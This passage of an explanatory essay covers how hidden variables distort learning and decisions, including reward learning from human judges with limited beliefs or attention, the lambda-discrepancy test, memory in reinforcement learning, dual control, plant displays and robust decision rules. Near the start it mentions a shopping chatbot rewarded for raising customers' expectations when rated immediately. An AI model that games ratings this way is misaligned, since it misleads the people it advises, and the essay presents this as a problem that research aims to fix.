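Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. If a developer knows the evaluator believed it did, he can attribute her approval to grasping rather than to what the hand really did. This works only if her beliefs vary enough. If she always believes either that the hand both grasped the ball and moved smoothly or that it did neither, he can learn from her scores only how much she values the two together. Lang and Forré also show that the developer doesn't need her exact features, as long as his own model can represent every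 set of values and scores that hers allows. They suggest building such a model from a large AI model's internal representations, but they haven't tested this.

*RLHS* (2025) tries to reduce the need to guess what people believe. A chatbot that advises shoppers is usually rated straight after the conversation, which rewards it for raising their expectations. With this method, the shopper rates the advice only after she has made a choice and a program has simulated the result. The rating can still be misleading if the simulation leaves out something that matters to her.

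Even a judge who can see everything may miss an important difference. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models this by multiplying the difference in return between two answers by a number for how much attention the comparison receives. People choose the better answer about 52.5% of the time if the answers differ by 0.1 and the multiplier is 1, or if they differ by 10 and the multiplier is 0.01. A standard reward model treats the answers in both pairs as nearly equal, although one in the second pair may have a serious flaw that people overlooked. Xing proves that choices alone can't generally distinguish a small difference from a lack of attention.

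Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking when most people choose correctly in every comparison. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C, and people make each comparison 1,000 times:

| Comparison | Wins for the better answer | Wins for the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 525 | 475 |
| B against C | 622 | 378 |
| A against C | 525 | 475 |

C's flaws are easy to see beside B but hard to see beside A, so B wins 1,097 comparisons in total and A wins 1,050. A standard reward model fitted to these results ranks B first.

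Xing found inconsistencies of this general kind in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different language models. The inconsistencies were larger than chance would explain, and no single set of scores could reproduce them. Uneven attention is one possible cause, but differences in voters' tastes could produce a similar pattern.

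## How can a missing variable be found, or allowed for if it cannot be named?

No single set of scores could reproduce the Chatbot Arena votes, so the standard model of the voters leaves something out, though the votes alone don't show what. Learning programs, engineers and plant operators can look for similar contradictions in their own estimates and forecasts. If the missing fact has left a trace in what they have already seen, a better memory or display may recover it. Otherwise, they need an experiment, a new instrument or a margin for error.

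### Two estimates that should agree

A learner can estimate a value one step at a time or by waiting for the actual payoff. If it sees the whole state, both methods give the same answer. The methods disagreed in the earlier example of two rooms that look alike, where a red corridor led to a lever worth +10 and a blue one to a lever worth −10. The learner took the red corridor 80% of the time.

| Corridor | One-step estimate | Estimate from waiting |
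|---|---|---|
| Red | 5.4 | 9 |
| Blue | 5.4 | −9 |

*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) turns this disagreement into a test. The *λ-discrepancy* is the typical difference between two estimates of the same values made with different settings of λ, which controls how long the learner waits before relying on its own estimates. Weighting the corridors by how often the learner takes them gives a discrepancy of √(0.8 × 3.6² + 0.2 × 14.4²), or 7.2. If the learner remembers the corridor's colour after entering the room, both methods give 9 and −9, so the discrepancy is zero.

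The test needs no list of hidden states, because the learner calculates both estimates from what it sees. Allen and colleagues proved that the discrepancy is always zero if each observation can come from only one state. They also proved that if any memoryless policy produces a discrepancy, almost every other one does too. However, the test does not show where information is missing. In the example, the two estimates differ for the corridors, which the learner can tell apart, but are both +6 for the rooms, which it can't.

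The same quantity can help a program learn what to remember. Allen and colleagues had a program with a memory make two value estimates, using different settings of λ, and trained the memory partly to make the estimates agree. They tested it on two versions of RockSample, in which a rover uses an unreliable sensor to find out which rocks are worth collecting, and on versions of Battleship and Pac-Man with limited information. Over 30 runs per method, the program did significantly better in all four tasks with this extra training than without it. In the larger RockSample, the programs without the extra training learnt to leave at once for a guaranteed 10 points and never improved.

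The test does not detect every missing variable. In one of the paper's examples, a program sees red or blue, then pink or cyan. It must then go up if the colours match (red with pink, or blue with cyan) and down if they don't. Each colour alone is equally likely to be part of a match or a mismatch, so both methods estimate a value of zero at every step. Allen and colleagues found that adding almost any random one-bit memory was enough to reveal the discrepancy.

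The test can find a variable that the learner has forgotten or could infer, but not one that only a new sensor would reveal. Suppose there are no corridors, and chance alone puts the learner in the north room 80% of the time. Both methods then estimate the lever's value as +6, so the discrepancy is zero, even though a sign on the door would raise the learner's average reward from 6 to 8. Because nothing in the past predicts which room comes next, the problem looks to the learner like an ordinary MDP with a random reward.

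A discrepancy of zero also does not guarantee safety. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that two histories can lead to the same predicted reward but differ in something that matters for choosing a safe action. If a delivery robot's reward counts only parcels, its value estimates may agree perfectly even when its memory no longer records a person behind a door.

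### Forecast errors with a pattern

Control engineers have long used a related test of forecasts instead of values. If a Kalman filter's model is right, the errors in its predicted measurements average zero, and past errors don't help predict the next one. If a boat's model leaves out a steady current, the errors keep falling on the same side. With 400 readings and a correct model, the correlation between successive errors should lie within about 0.1 of zero 95% of the time, so a correlation of 0.3 is strong evidence that the model is wrong.

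The workshop manager could have used this test when her supplier changed the steel. Her model gives a 34% chance that a machine is worn four weeks after a repair, but the true figure had risen to 87%. If a perfectly reliable inspector finds wear in eight of the next ten machines, her model gives only about a 0.4% chance of finding that many or more. Unlike Bayes' rule, this test compares her whole list of possibilities with the results, so she doesn't have to think of the steel first, though she still has to work out afterwards what changed.

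In *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore (2026) tried a version for learning programs. One statistical model predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. A second model tests whether two earlier observations would reduce the remaining error, and the score is the fraction by which the error falls. In CartPole, where a program balances a pole on a moving cart, the score was 0 when the program saw everything and 0.42 when Mysore hid the speeds.

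The score was much less reliable in a wider test. Mysore added noise that carried over from one step to the next, in 16 combinations of task and learning method. The score should have risen as more of the noise carried over, but it rose in only seven combinations and fell in eight. Mysore attributes this to the first model being flexible enough to learn the pattern in the noise, which left nothing for the second to detect. The score also depends on how the program acts. With the speeds hidden in CartPole, the score was only 0.002 when the program acted at random, so a check before training would have missed the problem.

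### What memory can restore

If a test shows that the past matters, the simplest remedy is to give the program the last few observations as a single input, which is called *stacking*. In CartPole, the speed can be calculated from two positions and the time between them. With the speeds hidden, Mysore's program scored 43 out of 500 using only the current observation and 500 when it also received the previous two.

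Stacking fails if the important observation is too old. In a task called the T-maze, a sign at the start shows whether the reward is up or down at the far end of a corridor. The right turn earns 4 and the wrong one loses 0.1, so guessing earns 1.95 on average. In a corridor of ten squares, a stack of four observations no longer includes the sign when the program has to turn. A *recurrent network* carries a list of numbers from step to step and updates it with a learnt rule:

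new memory = μ(observation, action, old memory)

Here it needs to keep only one fact, up or down, however long the corridor is.

It is hard to measure how much such a memory helps, because the improvement may come from a larger or better-tuned network instead. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that in some robot-walking tasks, recurrent programs that saw only positions beat memoryless ones that saw everything. Their benchmark therefore includes only *memory-improvable* tasks, in which extra information about the state clearly improves the score when other things are roughly equal.

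In Battleship, for example, the observation-only program learns whether its last shot hit. A program with perfect memory sees a grid of all its past hits and misses, and one with the full state also sees the ships. Memory cannot reveal ships that the program has not yet found, so perfect memory is a fairer upper limit than the full state. Tao and colleagues set that limit at the average score of the best strategy based on beliefs about where the ships are.

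Tao and colleagues tested three methods with memory: a recurrent network, the same network with the λ-discrepancy, and a transformer that takes a long window of past steps as input. All three scored between the observation-only program and the better-informed one on the benchmark's tasks. Memory therefore closed part of the gap, but they report the results as learning curves and don't calculate what share it closed. They left out a third maze that was too difficult for all three methods.

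The benchmark also weakens the case for the λ-discrepancy. When Tao and colleagues searched for its best settings, they got the same λ for both estimates in the T-maze and in the larger RockSample. Two estimates with the same λ should agree even if a variable is missing, so any benefit in those two tasks did not come from detecting hidden state.

Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories*, later ran both recurrent methods with the benchmark's settings. The two levelled off at about the same score in RockSample, and the λ-discrepancy did worse in a T-maze with 75 squares. The T-maze result is weak evidence about detecting hidden state, because the two values of λ were equal there. In the smaller RockSample, the values were far apart (0.1 and 0.95), which Allen and colleagues had found to work best, so the lack of an advantage there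 is evidence against the method.

Bhethanabhotla and colleagues mainly tested a new kind of memory. If each step of a recurrent network keeps 90% of a signal, only about 0.04% remains after 75 steps, which makes it hard to learn from distant events. Their network in effect rotates its memory at each step without changing the memory's overall size. It scored about twice as high as the older recurrent methods in the smaller RockSample task, but in the long T-maze it ended up only matching the ordinary recurrent network. It also did far better than the older methods in a survival game, though the researchers could not reproduce the benchmark's published results for those methods. They ran each method only five times in most tasks.

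A program given a record of the past may not learn to use it. In Gözel's boat problem, looking further ahead removed most of the loss, while past readings made little difference. Designs that store explicit beliefs, such as those for language-model agents, have a similar aim, but someone or something must keep the beliefs accurate.

### Acting in order to learn

When the past does not contain the answer, a decision maker may have to act to find out. Imagine a guest in a strange shower where the water is 10 degrees too cold. She doesn't know which way to turn the tap, and thinks each direction equally likely to make the water warmer. Suppose her discomfort is the square of the error in temperature. If she turns the tap far enough to change the temperature by u degrees, her average discomfort is

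[(10 − u)² + (10 + u)²] / 2 = 100 + u²

Her expected discomfort at the next moment is lowest if she leaves the tap alone. If she chooses on that basis, she learns nothing and faces the same calculation again, so her discomfort stays at 100 for as long as she showers. Turning the tap by one degree would raise her discomfort to 101 on average for one moment, but she would learn which way is warmer and could then correct the temperature completely.

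The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum analysed this problem in a series of papers in 1960 and 1961. He called it *dual control*, because the same signal both steers a system and tests it. A larger test is sometimes better. If the guest's sense of temperature has a typical error of one degree, a one-degree turn gives her the right answer 84% of the time. A three-degree turn raises her average discomfort to 109 but gives her the right answer 99.9% of the time.

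The guest, unlike the engineer with a Kalman filter, is uncertain about the effect of her own actions, so her uncertainty shrinks only if she acts. A cautious controller in her position uses weak signals because their effect is uncertain. Weak signals provide little information, and if the system slowly changes, the uncertainty grows and the controller weakens its signals further. Control engineers call this *turn-off*.

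In principle, a POMDP planner can work out how much to experiment if its model includes the unknown effect as a hidden variable. The exact calculation is usually too large, so engineers add small test signals or reward the controller for reducing its uncertainty. Deliberately varying actions can also expose a variable that the model omits. The seller in Esponda and Pouzo's example, who rarely charges 10, would discover sooner that her straight-line model of demand is wrong if she charged that price more often and compared her sales with her forecasts.

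Experiments on a reactor or a patient can be dangerous, so the best ones are easy to carry out and reverse. Closing the block valve at Three Mile Island was one such step, and it stopped a leak that the crew may not have diagnosed.

### Displays that make a contradiction visible

Operators may have all the readings they need and still miss a contradiction between them, because a traditional panel gives each component its own gauge and leaves operators to combine the readings. In 1992, Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen proposed an approach called *ecological interface design*. Designers work out what the system is for and which physical laws it must obey, such as the conservation of mass and energy, then draw the display so that a breach of these constraints is easy to see. Such a display can help with faults that no alarm or procedure was designed for, because mass and energy balances still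 hold during them.

At Texas City, a side-by-side display of the flows into and out of the tower would have shown that liquid was accumulating, whatever the level gauge read. After Three Mile Island, US regulators required similar reactors to display how far the water was below its boiling point.

In 1996, Pawlak and Vicente tested the approach on a simulated plant with two heated reservoirs. One group used a display that showed only the components, and the other used one that also showed the flows and balances of water and heat. After weeks of practice, the groups controlled the plant about equally well in normal conditions, but the group with the fuller display detected faults sooner and diagnosed them more accurately. In 2008, Burns and colleagues reported a similar pattern among nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator, where ecological displays helped most in events that the procedures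 did not cover.

These studies were small and used simulators. The displays also depend on their sensors, so a faulty flow meter can make an intact plant look as if it is leaking, and the designers must know which constraints matter. Still, presentation can make a difference. The seaweed farmers seemed to respond more to a summary of their trial than to the trial itself.

### When a new possibility appears

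Sometimes a person learns of a possibility that was never on her list, and Bayes' rule can't give it a probability. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this in 2013, known as *reverse Bayesianism*. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) gives it as a formula for any two events E and F that the person already had in mind:

new P(E) / new P(F) = old P(E) / old P(F)

Suppose the workshop manager thinks her machine is sound with probability 0.66 and worn with probability 0.34. A mechanic then tells her that such machines can also have a cracked frame, which she had never considered. The rule does not set a probability for this new possibility, but if she gives it 0.25, the rule reduces the other two to about 0.49 and 0.26, so "sound" remains 1.9 times as likely as "worn".

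The evidence that reveals a new possibility often also affects how likely the old ones are. If the manager first asked about cracks because she heard a rattle, and worn machines rattle twice as often as sound ones, "sound" should become slightly less likely than "worn". *Unforeseen Evidence* separates adding the new possibility from the ordinary update on the evidence.

A more serious objection is that a new variable can change how likely the old possibilities are. When the manager first hears that some steel is hard enough to wear out machines quickly, she should think wear more likely than before, even if she doesn't know which steel she has. Under the rule, she would keep the old ratio. The rule suits a separate new possibility, such as the cracked frame, better than an overlooked cause of something already on the list.

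It also matters who raises a possibility. A salesman may mention cracked frames because he sells a machine that doesn't have this problem. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) discusses the objection that another party may strategically choose what a person becomes aware of. It proposes applying the rule only to possibilities that the person can't rule out after considering why the other party spoke.

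Karni and Vierø's original rule applies only after the discovery. According to *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024), they later extended their approach to people who expect to discover things they can't yet describe. Past surprises can suggest how likely the next one is. In 1953, I. J. Good published a way to estimate this, which he credited to Alan Turing. If 100 breakdowns include 12 causes that occurred only once, the chance that the next breakdown has a new cause is about 12%. The estimate assumes that breakdowns keep arising in the same way, and it doesn't measure how much damage a new cause would do.

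### Choosing with a model that may be wrong

A decision maker who can't improve her model can still choose an action that does reasonably well even if the model is somewhat wrong. Bocconi University's *when models are wrong* gives the example of a government that must decide on a carbon tax using climate models that may leave out important variables.

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a method for such cases from robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers to tolerate errors in their models. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, derived a general version from assumptions about rational choice. The decision maker starts with a set Q of models that she takes seriously but doesn't fully trust. In Hansen and Sargent's version, she scores each action f by

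score(f) = min over p of [average payoff of f under p + w × (min over q in Q of R(p‖q))]

Here p is any set of probabilities, including ones that none of her models gives. R is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p is from a model q. She looks for probabilities that would make the action turn out badly, but the penalty w × R limits how far she strays from her models. A large w means that she trusts them, and a small w means that she is afraid they are wrong. With a single model, the formula becomes

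score(f) = −w × ln(average under q of e^(−payoff/w))

Suppose the workshop manager can accept a rush order. She earns 10 if the machine keeps running and loses 10 if it fails, while ordinary work would earn her a guaranteed 6. The chance of failure is 10% according to her model and 15% according to a colleague's.

| Trust in the models | Score of the order, her model only | Score of the order, both models |
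|---|---|---|
| Complete | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| w = 20 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| w = 10 | 5.1 | 3.3 |

If she trusts the models completely, she accepts the order whether she considers only her own model or both. With w = 20, she accepts it if she considers only her own model and refuses it if she considers both. With w = 10, she refuses it either way, and using her model alone, she acts as if the chance of failure were 45%.

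The formula gives her no way to choose w, but her decision can depend on it. With her model alone, she accepts the order if w is 14 and refuses it if w is 13. Hansen and Sargent suggest choosing w so that past data could not easily rule out the pessimistic probabilities. If two of her last 20 rush orders failed, a failure rate of 45% is hard to believe, because it would produce two or fewer failures only about 0.1% of the time. With w = 20, the pessimistic rate is 23%, which would do so about 12% of the time. Her records therefore support w = 20, but they can't show the effect of a change that has not happened yet, such as a new kind of steel.

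Another limitation is that the method protects her against an omitted variable only if that variable changes the odds of a failure she has already listed. The penalty is infinite for any outcome to which all her models give a probability of zero, so she never considers it. The formula would not protect her if, for example, the steel made the parts crack a year later in the customer's hands and she had not listed that outcome.

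If the manager's own model is right, caution lowers her earnings by 2 on average for each order she refuses, or 100 over 50 orders. She also gets no new evidence about how often rush orders fail, so she may never learn that she could have accepted them.
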